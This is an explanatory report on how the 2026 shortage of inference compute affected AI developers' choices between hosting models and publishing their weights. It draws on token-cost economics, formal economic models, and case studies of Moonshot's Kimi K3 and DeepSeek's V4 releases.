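# How a shortage of inference compute affects whether AI models are published or hosted, and which safety controls remain

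## Publishing weights, hosting a model, and the cost of serving users

A company that has trained an AI model can let other people use it in two main ways. It can run the model on computers it controls and answer requests over the internet, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, or it can publish the model as a set of files that anyone may download and run. Running a popular model takes many chips. If the company publishes the model instead, others can supply the chips, but they also gain most of the control over how people use it.

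During 2026, most of the large AI companies, in China as well as the United States, ran short of chips for answering requests. Some developers published strong models in the same period, which raises the question of whether the shortage led them to publish or they would have done so anyway. A second question is what control over a model's use remains after publication, and who holds it. The release of Kimi K3 by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI raises both questions.

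### Weights, training and inference

A language model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model or fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data to change its behaviour. In an open-weight release, the developer makes the weights available for download, with or without licence conditions. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) distinguishes this from open-source release, a term that in science and software implies public code, data and methods. Many developers call their AI models open without releasing the training data or the full code. The missing data and code matter little for questions of control, because the weights alone are enough to run and alter the model.

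Training happens before release and can occupy tens of thousands of processors for weeks or months. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests, and its cost recurs with every request. Inference compute is the chips and running time this takes. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, Lennart Heim, who formerly led research on computing power at the RAND Corporation, explains that if ten times as many people use a model ten times as heavily, the provider needs close to a hundred times the compute. A flat monthly fee made sense for older internet services such as Google's office software, because heavy users cost little more to serve than light ones, but a heavy chatbot user can use more compute than the subscription pays for.

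### Why each answer costs chip time and memory

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives a worked example of token costs for a rack of 72 linked Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model with about a trillion published weights.

A model produces each answer in two stages. During prefill, the chips process the whole input at once and store intermediate results for every token in a working memory, the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them. During decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. For every new token, the chips must read the weights from memory again, about 500 gigabytes in this case, along with the user's whole cache. The speed of prefill therefore depends mainly on how fast the chips can compute, and the speed of decode on how fast memory can deliver data.

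One reading of the weights takes the rack about 0.87 milliseconds and can serve many users at the same moment. Providers therefore group requests into batches. The cache belongs to a single user, and nobody else can share the cost of reading it. For requests of 8,000 tokens with answers of 1,000 tokens, Epoch AI puts the time to finish a batch of *B* users at roughly

max(1.5*B*, 869 + 0.5*B*) milliseconds.

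The first term is the time spent on arithmetic. The second is the time spent on memory traffic, which is 869 milliseconds to read the weights a thousand times plus half a millisecond per user for the caches. Up to about 870 users, each additional user raises the rack's total output, because more people share the fixed 869 milliseconds. Beyond that, arithmetic is the limit, and each additional user slows everyone else down without raising total output. With inputs of 25,000 tokens, arithmetic becomes the limit at 130 users.

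As inputs get longer, the cache grows and the amount of arithmetic grows even faster. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 real test runs, then estimated how many output tokens a second all of the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could have produced at the end of 2025 if they had run only Kimi K2.6. The estimate was 20 billion with 8,000-token inputs, 6 billion with 25,000-token inputs and 500 million with 128,000-token inputs. Making the inputs 16 times as long therefore cut the estimated output by a factor of 40.

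This is why agents use so much capacity. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, reading files, running programs and feeding the results back into its own input. A typical request from a coding agent has about 25,000 tokens of input, and long sessions reach several hundred thousand. Agents also use more tokens per task. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, put the increase at tens or hundreds of times, according to Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026). The two effects multiply, because an agent uses more tokens and each token takes more compute to produce.

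### Forms of release

Between keeping a model secret and publishing it lie several intermediate forms. The table orders them by how much control the developer keeps.

| Form of release | Who holds the weights | Who can use the model | What the developer controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The developer | Its own staff | All use |
| Limited access | The developer | Customers it has picked | Every request, and who may send one |
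| Hosted | The developer | Anyone who signs up | Every request, and whether an account stays open |
| Licensed to chosen hosts | The developer and companies under contract with it | The hosts' customers | Whatever the contract obliges the hosts to do |
| Open-weight | Anyone who downloads them | Anyone with the hardware, and customers of anyone who has it | Only the copies it runs itself |

A developer can host its model on rented computers and still decide who gets to use it. A third-party host is a company other than the developer that runs the model and sells access to it, either under a licence from the developer or with weights it has downloaded. Self-hosting means running downloaded weights on hardware one owns or rents. A developer can also publish a model and host it at the same time, as Moonshot did when it published Kimi K2.6 and sold access to it through its own API.

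In a staged release, the developer moves down the table in steps, for example by offering hosted access first and publishing the weights some months later. The developer cannot recall published weights, because others can copy and redistribute them indefinitely. Licence terms are a weak substitute for recall. Özcan and colleagues point to reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's open-weight models although the licence forbade it.

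Four kinds of control depend on requests passing through a computer operated by the developer or a company answerable to it. Monitoring means recording and examining use to find abuse. A classifier is a separate model or component that checks requests or answers and blocks prohibited ones. A rate limit caps how much one customer can use in a given time. Account-level enforcement means identifying a customer and then warning, restricting or banning them. A developer that publishes weights gives up all four controls on copies it does not run.

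When a model's weights are published, the only safeguards included are those trained into them, such as a tendency to refuse certain requests. Tamper resistance is how well such safeguards withstand later changes to the weights. How much the developer's loss of control matters depends on marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible.

### What a developer short of chips can do

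Rationing is the most common response. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 Anthropic tightened its limits on subscribers' use on weekdays between 8 a.m. and 2 p.m. Eastern time, and OpenAI set new daily limits for its Plus subscribers. Some heavy users of Anthropic's Claude used up a five-hour allowance in twenty minutes. Large corporate customers also faced limits. Constantin's *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Google capped Meta's use of its Gemini models because it could not supply as much capacity as Meta wanted.

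A developer can also raise prices until demand falls to what its chips can serve. Heim expects this to happen eventually, but he thinks companies prefer limits for now because limits let every customer keep some access. Higher prices also risk sending users to a rival. In April, Alibaba's cloud division chose an approach between the two. It stopped selling its basic coding package and kept only a premium one, which often sold out.

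Serving a smaller model is a less visible way to save chips. ChatGPT's automatic mode sends easy questions to a model that answers immediately and reserves slower, more compute-intensive reasoning for hard ones. Anthropic made a smaller model, Claude Sonnet, the default. Epoch AI thinks this could be a mild hardship, since small models have quickly caught up with the best models of the previous generation.

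A developer that rents more capacity can keep both its customers and control of its model, but renting is expensive. By November 2026, SpaceX earned more than half its revenue by renting AI computing power to Anthropic and Google, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share-offering documents, puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. These commitments are risky because they bind Anthropic for years while its customers can leave at any time, a mismatch Kahn (2026) describes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said he would rather lose some customers for a while than bankrupt the company by overestimating demand. Few smaller developers could raise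 such sums.

Licensing the model to chosen hosts lets a developer use other companies' chips without releasing the weights to everyone. This works only if the hosts have spare chips. Many hosts lease capacity from the big cloud companies and resell it, and they were also finding capacity harder to get, according to The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips*.

A developer short of compute can also delay a model's release, either to everyone or to all but a few customers. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its newest model to about forty organisations. Tunguz (2026), in *AI compute crisis 2026*, attributes this to both capacity and security, so the case is weak evidence for the effect of a shortage alone.

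Publishing a model's weights requires almost no inference compute from the developer, because whoever runs the model pays for the chips. However, it adds no chips to the world's supply. It is also the only one of these responses that a developer cannot reverse when more capacity arrives, whereas a company can lift a quota or let a lease run out.

How much compute a developer has for serving users depends partly on its own priorities, so a developer that says it cannot serve its users may be choosing to train its next model instead. Heim cites reports that about 60 percent of AI companies' compute went to research and development and the rest to serving users. OpenAI closed its video generator Sora partly to free chips, and Alibaba's Qwen unit suspended non-essential work over the Spring Festival holiday to do the same.

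### The shortage of 2026

The compute shortage was clear by April. The hourly rent of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, the same generation as the GB200, had risen 48 percent in two months to $4.08, according to Tunguz. CoreWeave, a large AI cloud provider, had raised its prices by more than 20 percent and its minimum contract for smaller customers from one year to three. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* also cites a forecast from Bank of America analysts that demand would exceed supply through at least 2029. In China, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu imposed periodic quotas on their cloud services.

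The shortage had not ended by the autumn. In late October, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that "we still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Amazon and Google described much the same position that week. *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud* (Sean, 2026), a newsletter comparison of the three, counts more than $560 billion of signed contracts at each, with customers signing faster than the companies can add capacity.

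Demand for inference appears to be growing faster than capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the world's inference capacity grows about 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens that Google and other providers process has grown about tenfold. The comparison is rough because token counts combine small and large models. Epoch AI also found that existing chips could still have handled all the world's traffic with a model the size of Kimi K2.6, provided the inputs were short or medium-length. It expected a shortage mainly of capacity for long agent tasks.

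In *Starving Genies*, Beck argues that the economics of inference, rather than a hardware shortage, led Google, Amazon and Anthropic to cut their users' limits at the same time. Google and Amazon have their own chips, and Anthropic has a preferential supply agreement. Shortages of buildings or power would have hit the three companies at different times. But the shared timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because TSMC makes both Google's and Nvidia's chips, and coding agents drove up demand across the industry at once. The distinction still matters for publication, because a company that loses money on each answer can charge more, while one that cannot get chips has fewer options.

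The rental market loosened in November. SpaceX cut the price of small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12, and Anthropic chose not to renew its lease on some 50,000 older H200 chips, according to a research firm's note summarised in 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply, and brokers quoted in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* knew of start-ups quietly trying to offload servers they had rented. This is evidence against a shortage that affects everyone equally. Even so, SpaceX's reduced price was more than double the April figure, although the two prices come from different sellers and may cover different contracts. Cheaper servers in the United States may also do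 little for Chinese developers, who face restrictions on buying Nvidia's advanced chips.

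## Why a developer short of compute might publish weights: the economic argument

A developer whose chips are all in use earns nothing from the customers it turns away. If it publishes the weights, other companies can serve those customers on their own chips, and the developer loses few sales it could have made. A shortage therefore weakens the main commercial reason for keeping a model closed, which is that outside hosts would take the developer's business.

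### How a shortage could lead to publication

When more people want a new model than the developer can serve, the developer rations access, and the users it turns away do without or pick a rival's model. If the developer publishes the weights, hosting companies can offer the model to these users. Some of the developer's existing customers will also move to a host, but people who were waiting take their places, so the developer's chips stay busy. The developer loses pricing power because customers can buy the same model from several sellers, but more people use its model, and it may collect fees from the hosts.

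Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, argues in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing a model's weights can "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that other companies have paid for and built. He expected large platforms such as Databricks to offer Kimi K3 once the weights were out, while Moonshot kept selling subscriptions and access through its own API. Wide adoption also gives a young company influence that it lacks the hardware to win alone. Chan says limited compute makes publication more attractive to Chinese developers, but he doesn't go as far as saying it explains why they publish.

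Publishing a model's weights doesn't create more chips, so the argument works only if hosts have spare chips or can earn more from the new model than from the one it replaces.

In a variant of the argument, publication is valuable even to a developer that could serve everyone, because it frees chips for research. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in one year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that a company with so few chips struggles to serve its users and train its next model at the same time. Zhou, Kourabi and Patel (2025), in *DeepSeek Debrief*, think the Chinese developer DeepSeek chose training. It served its own users with as few chips as possible and kept the rest for research, while other cloud companies hosted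 its published models. Use of DeepSeek's models on those hosts grew almost twentyfold in about five months.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people want to buy 10 trillion tokens a day from a model, and the developer earns $1 per million tokens after serving costs. If the developer publishes the weights, competition cuts that margin to $0.80. Outside hosts then serve 5 trillion tokens a day and pay the developer $0.10 per million.

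A developer that can serve 3 trillion tokens a day earns $3.0 million a day if it keeps the weights private. If it publishes them, the hosts take 5 trillion tokens of daily demand, and the remaining 5 trillion is still more than the developer can serve. It then earns $2.4 million a day from its own customers and $0.5 million from the hosts, for a total of $2.9 million, which is $0.1 million less than it would earn without publishing.

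With capacity for 10 trillion, the same developer earns $10 million a day if it does not publish the weights. After publication, it has customers for only half its chips. It earns $4.0 million a day from those customers and $0.5 million from the hosts, so publication costs it $5.5 million a day.

A developer that can serve up to 10 trillion tokens a day earns $1 million a day per trillion tokens of capacity if it doesn't publish the weights. If it does publish them, it earns $0.8 million a day per trillion tokens of capacity, counting only the first 5 trillion, plus a fixed $0.5 million a day.

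| Capacity (trillion tokens a day) | Income if only the developer hosts | Income if it publishes | Cost of publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2.0m | $2.1m | −$0.1m |
| 3 | $3.0m | $2.9m | $0.1m |
| 5 | $5.0m | $4.5m | $0.5m |
| 7 | $7.0m | $4.5m | $2.5m |
| 10 | $10.0m | $4.5m | $5.5m |

As capacity increases to 5 trillion tokens, the cost of publishing rises slowly because the developer loses only part of its margin on each sale. Above 5 trillion, it loses whole sales, and each additional trillion tokens of capacity raises the cost by $1 million a day. A developer with capacity for less than 2.5 trillion tokens earns more by publishing, even if it gets nothing else from wider use.

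Over a year, $0.1 million a day adds up to about $37 million, and $5.5 million a day adds up to about $2 billion. The benefits of wide adoption could plausibly cover the smaller sum. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* lists some of these benefits for Moonshot, which was little known in the United States until programmers adopted its earlier open models. Releasing models openly brought Moonshot feedback and visibility, which can bring customers and investors. Webster adds that an admired open release helps a start-up recruit.

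The result depends heavily on the fee and the margin. If hosts pay nothing, publication costs the developer with 3 trillion tokens of capacity $0.6 million a day. If hosts pay the $0.10 and competition does not reduce the margin, publishing earns $3.5 million and beats keeping the model closed. Early prices for Kimi K3 suggest that the margin may not fall far. Willison (2026) counted seven hosts offering the model on the day Moonshot released the weights, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens. A month later, Wallstreetcn's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了* reported that Together AI and Modal charged close to Moonshot's prices and DigitalOcean charged slightly less. But K3's licence requires most hosts to sign an agreement with Moonshot, so prices might fall further for a model that anyone could host without one.

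The length of the shortage also matters, because publication is irreversible. Suppose a developer has capacity for 3 trillion tokens for 100 days and then for 10 trillion for another 100. Publishing costs it $10 million during the shortage and $550 million afterwards. A shortage is therefore a good reason to publish only if it will last for most of the time that customers want the model.

### Raising prices and licensing hosts privately

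A seller with more customers than it can serve would normally raise its price. Suppose that in the example a margin of $2 would reduce demand to 3 trillion tokens a day. The developer, which has capacity for 3 trillion, could then serve all of it and earn $6 million a day. Compared with that, publication would cost it $3.1 million a day instead of $0.1 million. The true loss would be somewhat smaller, because 2 trillion tokens of demand go unserved even after publication, so the developer and the hosts could all charge a little more.

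The shortage argument therefore applies to developers that cannot or will not charge what the market would bear. Some prefer to ration, as many did in 2026. Others have close competitors and would lose most of their customers if they doubled their margin. A developer short of chips loses least by publishing its weights when a rival sells a model nearly as good.

Private licensing is a stronger objection to the argument for publishing. Suppose the developer licenses the weights to a few hosts that agree by contract to keep them secret. The hosts serve the same 5 trillion tokens a day and pay the same $0.10 per million tokens, and because there are so few sellers, the margin stays at $1 per million. A developer with capacity for 3 trillion tokens a day then earns $3.5 million a day, more than it would by publishing or by hosting alone. It could probably charge the hosts more than $0.10, since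 they couldn't get the weights for free. It could also require them to monitor use, and let the contracts lapse once it has enough chips of its own. In this example, the shortage gives the developer a reason to let other companies host the model, but no reason to publish it.

### When publication beats a private licence

Publication can still be the better choice if private licensing would be difficult or would miss many potential customers. A developer with little bargaining power may find no host willing to sign on good terms, because hosting a very large model takes engineering work and many chips, and an unknown company cannot show that customers will come. Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed, and according to Interconnected it attracted so little interest that the company published the weights of later ones. In an interview quoted in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight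 Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), product manager Li Zixuan described similar reasoning at Zhipu, where DeepSeek's success had persuaded leaders that a company could become famous by publishing its model and still earn money from its API and other partnerships.

A developer has more bargaining power once customers want its model. In August 2026 Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, asking for up to 30 percent of what they would earn from K3, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026). Anyone could already download the weights, so Moonshot's claim to a share depended on its licence and on whatever help it could give the hosts.

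Contracts can also be hard to write and enforce. Wallstreetcn reports that Moonshot and the three cloud companies had not settled which revenue to share, what usage data Moonshot would receive or how to audit the number of tokens sold. These problems can be overcome, since Moonshot had already signed similar agreements with some smaller cloud platforms. Interconnected argues that the US government could also block a contract with a Chinese company more easily than the download of a public file. A developer avoids both the contractual and the legal difficulties by publishing under a licence that requires no agreement. Moonshot still faced both because it asked hosts for contracts when it published K3.

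Many potential customers will not use the developer's own servers. Li said American companies "just don't accept your API" when the seller is Chinese. *American AI is locked down and proprietary. It's losing*, a commentary on US developers, points to rules against sending certain data to Chinese servers. A private licence with an American host would satisfy some of these customers. Publication also reaches companies that insist on running the model themselves or want a supplier that cannot cut them off. But James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, warns in Scientific American that users of an open-weight model may not know what is in it.

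Publishing weights costs a developer less when some customers distrust its servers, even if it has plenty of chips. Suppose the developer with capacity for 10 trillion tokens has customers for only 4 trillion on its own servers. Without publication, it earns $4.0 million a day. With publication, the hosts sell their 5 trillion tokens to customers who would never have used the developer's servers. The developer then earns $3.2 million from its own customers and $0.5 million from the hosts, so publication costs it $0.3 million a day. A Chinese developer that publishes a strong model while rationing access could be responding to either a shortage of chips or distrust of its servers.

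A shortage of compute alone is not enough to make a developer publish its weights. In mid-2025, Zhou and colleagues described Anthropic as short of compute, much like DeepSeek, but Anthropic kept its models closed, accepted slower responses and rented chips from Amazon and Google. It had customers who trusted its servers and enough money to rent more chips.

### What the formal models leave out

Economists and computer scientists have built formal models of when a developer should release an AI model openly. Three of these formal models are relevant to this argument, but none includes a limit on how many requests the developer can serve.

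The GPTs in the title of Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, are general-purpose technologies, of which language models may be one. In Habibi's model, a technology firm owns a language model of quality *q*, and a free open model of lower quality is also available. Software companies choose between the two. Each company has a position *x* between 0 and 1, and language models are less useful to companies with a higher *x*. A company that uses the firm's model earns

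e^(−γ*x*)(*qk*)^α − *k* − *P*,

where *k* is the compute it uses, *P* is the price of access, γ sets how quickly usefulness falls with *x*, and α sets how quickly the returns to more compute diminish. The firm owns a share of the software companies, and Habibi calls this share its size.

If the firm publishes its model, everyone uses it for free, and their use improves it for the next period, which benefits the firm through its own products. If the firm keeps the model closed, it collects *P* from outside companies, but only its own use improves the model. Outsiders who choose the free alternative improve that model instead. Publishing is irreversible, so keeping the model closed preserves the firm's option to publish later.

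In this model, the firm publishes only if its lead over the best open model is small, because a large lead lets it charge more for access. Habibi's data on actual releases show a similar pattern. The model also predicts that medium-sized firms are the most likely to publish. A firm with few products of its own stays closed because it gains little from faster improvement and needs the income from selling access. A very large firm also stays closed, because outsiders would add little to the improvement it gets from its own use.

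In Habibi's analysis, outside companies pay for their own compute even when they buy access to a closed model. The firm has no serving costs and can sell to any number of customers, so staying closed is more like private licensing than hosting. If the firm could serve only a limited number of outsiders, it would earn less from staying closed, and the customers it turned away would use the free model and so improve a competitor. If the limit affected only these sales, publishing would be worth as much as before, so the firm would be willing to publish with a somewhat larger lead. This result follows from Habibi's equations, although Habibi does not derive it.

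Habibi's model predicts that a start-up with few products of its own will stay closed. That is hard to reconcile with companies such as Moonshot, which publish their weights, unless their lead over other open models is very small. A chip shortage or distrust might explain the discrepancy. Habibi also finds that a firm planning to stay closed charges less than the price that would maximize its revenue that period, so that fewer customers go to the free model and improve it. This reason for low prices is much weaker in a shortage, because a low price cannot keep customers whom the firm has no capacity to serve.

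Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, study a developer that fears losing a customer to a later competitor. The customer builds an application on the developer's model in one period and can switch to a competitor's model in the next. The developer chooses a high or low fee and a level of openness, which covers documentation and tools as well as weights. Greater openness makes its own model cheaper to adapt. It also makes switching cheaper, because the customer can reuse the public tools with the competitor's model. Experience with the first model works in the other direction, since it makes staying cheaper. If both developers charge the same fee in the second period, the customer stays when

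*kQ* ≥ η,

where *Q* is how much it used the first model, *k* is how much it learned from each unit of use, and η is the openness the developer chose at the start.

If the customer learns little from using the model, the developer opens it fully, charges the high fee and accepts that the customer will leave. If the customer learns more, the developer restricts openness to keep the customer. If the customer learns more still, the developer may lower the fee, which encourages more use and lets the developer be more open without losing the customer. In one set of values that Xu and colleagues use for illustration, full openness is 1.5. With those values and *k* at 0.2, the developer keeps the customer only if openness is at most 0.33 at the high fee or 0.82 at the low one.

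Xu and colleagues leave self-hosting, other hosts and the developer's serving costs out of their economic model. The customer has to buy access from the developer even if the AI model is fully open, so the analysis cannot show what happens when outside hosts relieve a shortage. In an extension, the customer also pays for resources such as compute, but can always buy more. Xu and colleagues do identify a motive for openness unrelated to chips, since a developer that expects to lose its customers soon has little reason to withhold anything.

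Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, come closest to including the cost of inference. They treat openness as a scale from 0 to 1. As a developer moves up the scale, users take over the work of hosting, and its own running costs fall to zero. It gives up revenue from selling access but gains in reputation. A regulator then sets a threshold θ and fines any developer whose openness falls below it. The smallest fine that would move a fully closed developer up to the threshold is

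*p* = θ(δα₁ + α₀ − εα₁ − *c*α₁).

Here α₀ is the model's performance at release and α₁ its performance after another company has adapted it. The developer's share of the revenue from a closed model is δ, the reputational gain from openness is ε, and running costs are *c*. When inference is expensive, *c* is higher and a smaller fine is enough to make the developer open its model.

This supports part of the shortage argument, but high running costs are different from a shortage of chips. A developer with high running costs can still serve every customer who pays enough to cover them, while one with no free chips earns nothing from the next customer, whatever price it has set. Running costs are also small in the examples that Qiu and colleagues plot, between 1 and 10 percent of revenue. In their results without regulation, the model's strength matters more than running costs, and developers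 of stronger models generally prefer to keep them closed.

### Predictions that evidence can check

If shortages of compute lead developers to publish, several things should be observable:

- A developer should decide to publish after it runs short of chips or can see a shortage coming. If it had already promised the weights, or had always published its models, it must have had other reasons.
- After publication, the developer's own chips should stay busy while total use of the model rises well beyond what it could have served. If its own sales fall sharply instead, the hosts have taken customers it could have kept.
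- The same developer should publish less, or later, as it obtains more chips. This comparison is especially useful because foreign customers' distrust of its servers probably changes much more slowly than its capacity.
- American and European developers that are short of chips should publish more often than well-supplied ones. If only Chinese developers follow the pattern, distrust or government policy is a more likely cause.
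- Developers should be most willing to publish the models that strain their capacity most, which are usually their newest and strongest. Habibi's model predicts that they will hold these back if they lead other open models by a wide margin. OpenAI and Google publish some models but keep their most capable ones closed, which fits Habibi's prediction better.
- A developer that can easily license its model to hosts in private should do that instead. If it publishes anyway, it probably values wide adoption for its own sake, and might have published without a shortage.

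## Case evidence: Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu in 2025 and 2026

Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI all published strong models in 2026 while they were short of chips to serve customers. The dates of their announcements can partly show whether the shortage led them to publish. Reporters often added explanations that the companies did not give.

### Moonshot AI and Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026), although some news reports give 17 July. With 2.8 trillion weights, K3 was larger than any earlier open model. At first, customers could use it only through Moonshot's own apps and API. In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot promised to publish the full weights by 27 July. It was already preparing "inference partners", companies that would host the model. Moonshot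 recommended running K3 on at least 64 linked AI chips, so most people who wanted to use the model without going through Moonshot would need such a host.

On 19 July Moonshot paused sales of new consumer subscriptions and reserved its available compute for existing subscribers. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) quotes a company statement on X saying that demand over 48 hours had "pushed close to the limits of our current capacity". Moonshot promised to add capacity and reopen subscriptions in batches. TechNode reports that, in a separate notice, the company told users that requests had far exceeded its projections.

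Shen connects the pause with US export controls on advanced chips. Caixin's *Kimi K3 Demand Surge Forces Moonshot AI to Pause Sign-Ups* (2026) cites K3's aggressive pricing as well as its rapid adoption. Moonshot mentioned neither export controls nor prices in the remarks Shen quotes. The difference between these explanations matters because a company can raise a low price within a day but cannot quickly get around export controls.

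Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July as a 1.56-terabyte download, "as promised" (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026). Less than two days before the deadline, the model's page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, still showed a countdown to that date (Hugging Face, *Kimi-K3*, 2026).

Moonshot had promised the weights three days before it paused subscriptions, so the pause cannot have caused the decision to publish. Press accounts make the two events easy to connect. Scientific American, for example, described the pause and then the planned release in consecutive sentences.

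Moonshot may still have expected a shortage when it made the promise. In April, Caixin listed it among the Chinese developers whose APIs were overloaded or suspended, and reported that Kimi had repeatedly restricted access. The company therefore knew three months before the launch that demand could exceed its capacity. Its early work with hosts is also consistent with an expected shortage, but any developer publishing a model this large would need to do similar work, even with enough chips.

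Other details suggest that Moonshot did not foresee how severe the shortage would be. Demand surprised the company, and it launched K3 with maximum reasoning effort as the default, leaving lower-effort modes, which use less compute, for later updates. If it had expected to run out of chips within days, it would have had good reason to offer a lower-effort mode from the start.

The shortage does not seem to have changed Moonshot's release schedule. Moonshot had promised the weights by 27 July, so it could have published them sooner and let outside hosts serve the customers it turned away after 19 July. It still waited another eight days, although the hosts may have needed that time to prepare, and Moonshot may have needed it to negotiate the agreements that K3's licence requires of most of them.

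### Moonshot before and after K3

Moonshot was probably short of chips long before it began publishing its models. Huxiu's *KIMI之殇* (2026), an essay on Kimi's lack of compute, describes a dinner in 2024 between one of Moonshot's co-founders and an entrepreneur whose business customers were willing to pay for applications built on Kimi. The co-founder turned him down because Moonshot did not have enough compute. Outside hosts could have served these customers if Moonshot had published the weights, but it kept its first Kimi model closed.

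This is one guest's recollection after two years, and it doesn't show how often Moonshot refused such business. If it is accurate, Moonshot was short of chips both when it kept its models closed and when it published them, so something else must have changed its policy. Interconnected attributes the change to the closed model's poor reception. That is hard to reconcile with Huxiu's description of Kimi in 2024 as one of the most popular AI products in China, unless Interconnected was referring mainly to users abroad.

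Moonshot was releasing open models well before K3. It published Kimi K2 in July 2025 under a modified version of the MIT licence, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, change and resell the work. In the K3 launch post, Moonshot said its models had been the largest open models for nine of the previous twelve months. Because Moonshot advertises this record, it would probably have published K3 even with plenty of chips.

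Complaints about limits on Moonshot's own service continued after it published K3. The company released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October. Huxiu reported that some subscribers on plans costing 199 or 699 yuan a month soon complained about their allowances, and that a few on the cheaper plan had nearly used theirs up after several complex tasks. One developer ran 49 requests through two 699-yuan accounts and estimated that, at API prices, the old plan had been worth about 1.94 times as much as the new one.

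Moonshot had also cut its API prices by about a third, from 20 to 13 yuan per million input tokens and from 100 to 68 yuan for output. If the developer valued each plan at its own model's prices, the number of tokens a subscriber received fell by only about a fifth. Huxiu's author cautions that outsiders cannot judge from such tests how short of compute Moonshot was. The complaints fit the prediction that a developer's own chips stay busy after publication, but they would also fit a company trying to lose less money on its heaviest subscribers.

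### DeepSeek's V4 models

DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 models, including the weights, on 24 April 2026. V4 comes in a large version called Pro and a much smaller one called Flash. In its English announcement, DeepSeek (2026) advertised both as available immediately through its API and did not mention a shortage.

DeepSeek said Pro cost up to twelve times as much as Flash because "constraints in high-end compute capacity" limited how much Pro service it could offer, according to Baptista of Reuters. It said the price could fall sharply in the second half of the year, once it had large systems built from Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. In *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China's AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*, Chow and Chen report a similar warning about throughput, the number of tokens a service can produce in a given time. Baptista also links the constraints to US export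 controls.

The sizes of the two models support DeepSeek's explanation of the price. Pro has 5.6 times as many weights as Flash and uses 3.8 times as many for each token, but it costs twelve times as much. The price gap therefore probably reflects more than the difference in running costs, and DeepSeek seems to have used the high price to limit demand to what its chips could serve. It published Pro's weights anyway, so any host with enough spare chips could undercut it.

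Earlier, in late March, DeepSeek's service was down for nearly twelve hours. Caixin mentions this outage in its account of the shortage, but it may have had another cause.

DeepSeek's general policy of openness is older than these problems. By January 2025, it had decided to publish all its models, according to *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters profile republished by Fidelity. It had also avoided building apps, preferring to supply models that other companies would turn into products.

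DeepSeek's own service was limited in 2025 too, at least partly by choice. Zhou and colleagues described how it served users with few chips so that it could keep the rest for research. Using more of them to serve customers could have made it money. In February 2025, DeepSeek calculated that its R1 model brought in $562,027 on an average day, with a profit of 545 percent over cost, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. ChinaTalk adds that DeepSeek considered closing its consumer products that year because it put so little effort into them, but kept them because users were loyal. Outside hosts were therefore taking on work that DeepSeek did not much want, though customers might have noticed only a shortage.

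### What DeepSeek's founder told investors

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, discussed these choices with potential investors at a meeting in May 2026. A transcript leaked in July, but DeepSeek has not confirmed that it is authentic. In *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, Feng (2026) reports that Liang repeatedly spoke of "restraint", a principle Feng sees in the company's open models and low prices.

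According to Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*, Liang told investors that DeepSeek was likely to keep its most advanced models open and that this did not prevent it from making money. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Fortune (2026) also reports that Liang pledged to keep developing open models, which gives some support to that part of the transcript. Liang called computing power the company's biggest constraint, but Reuters presents this as a reason for the gap with the United States, separate from his remarks about openness.

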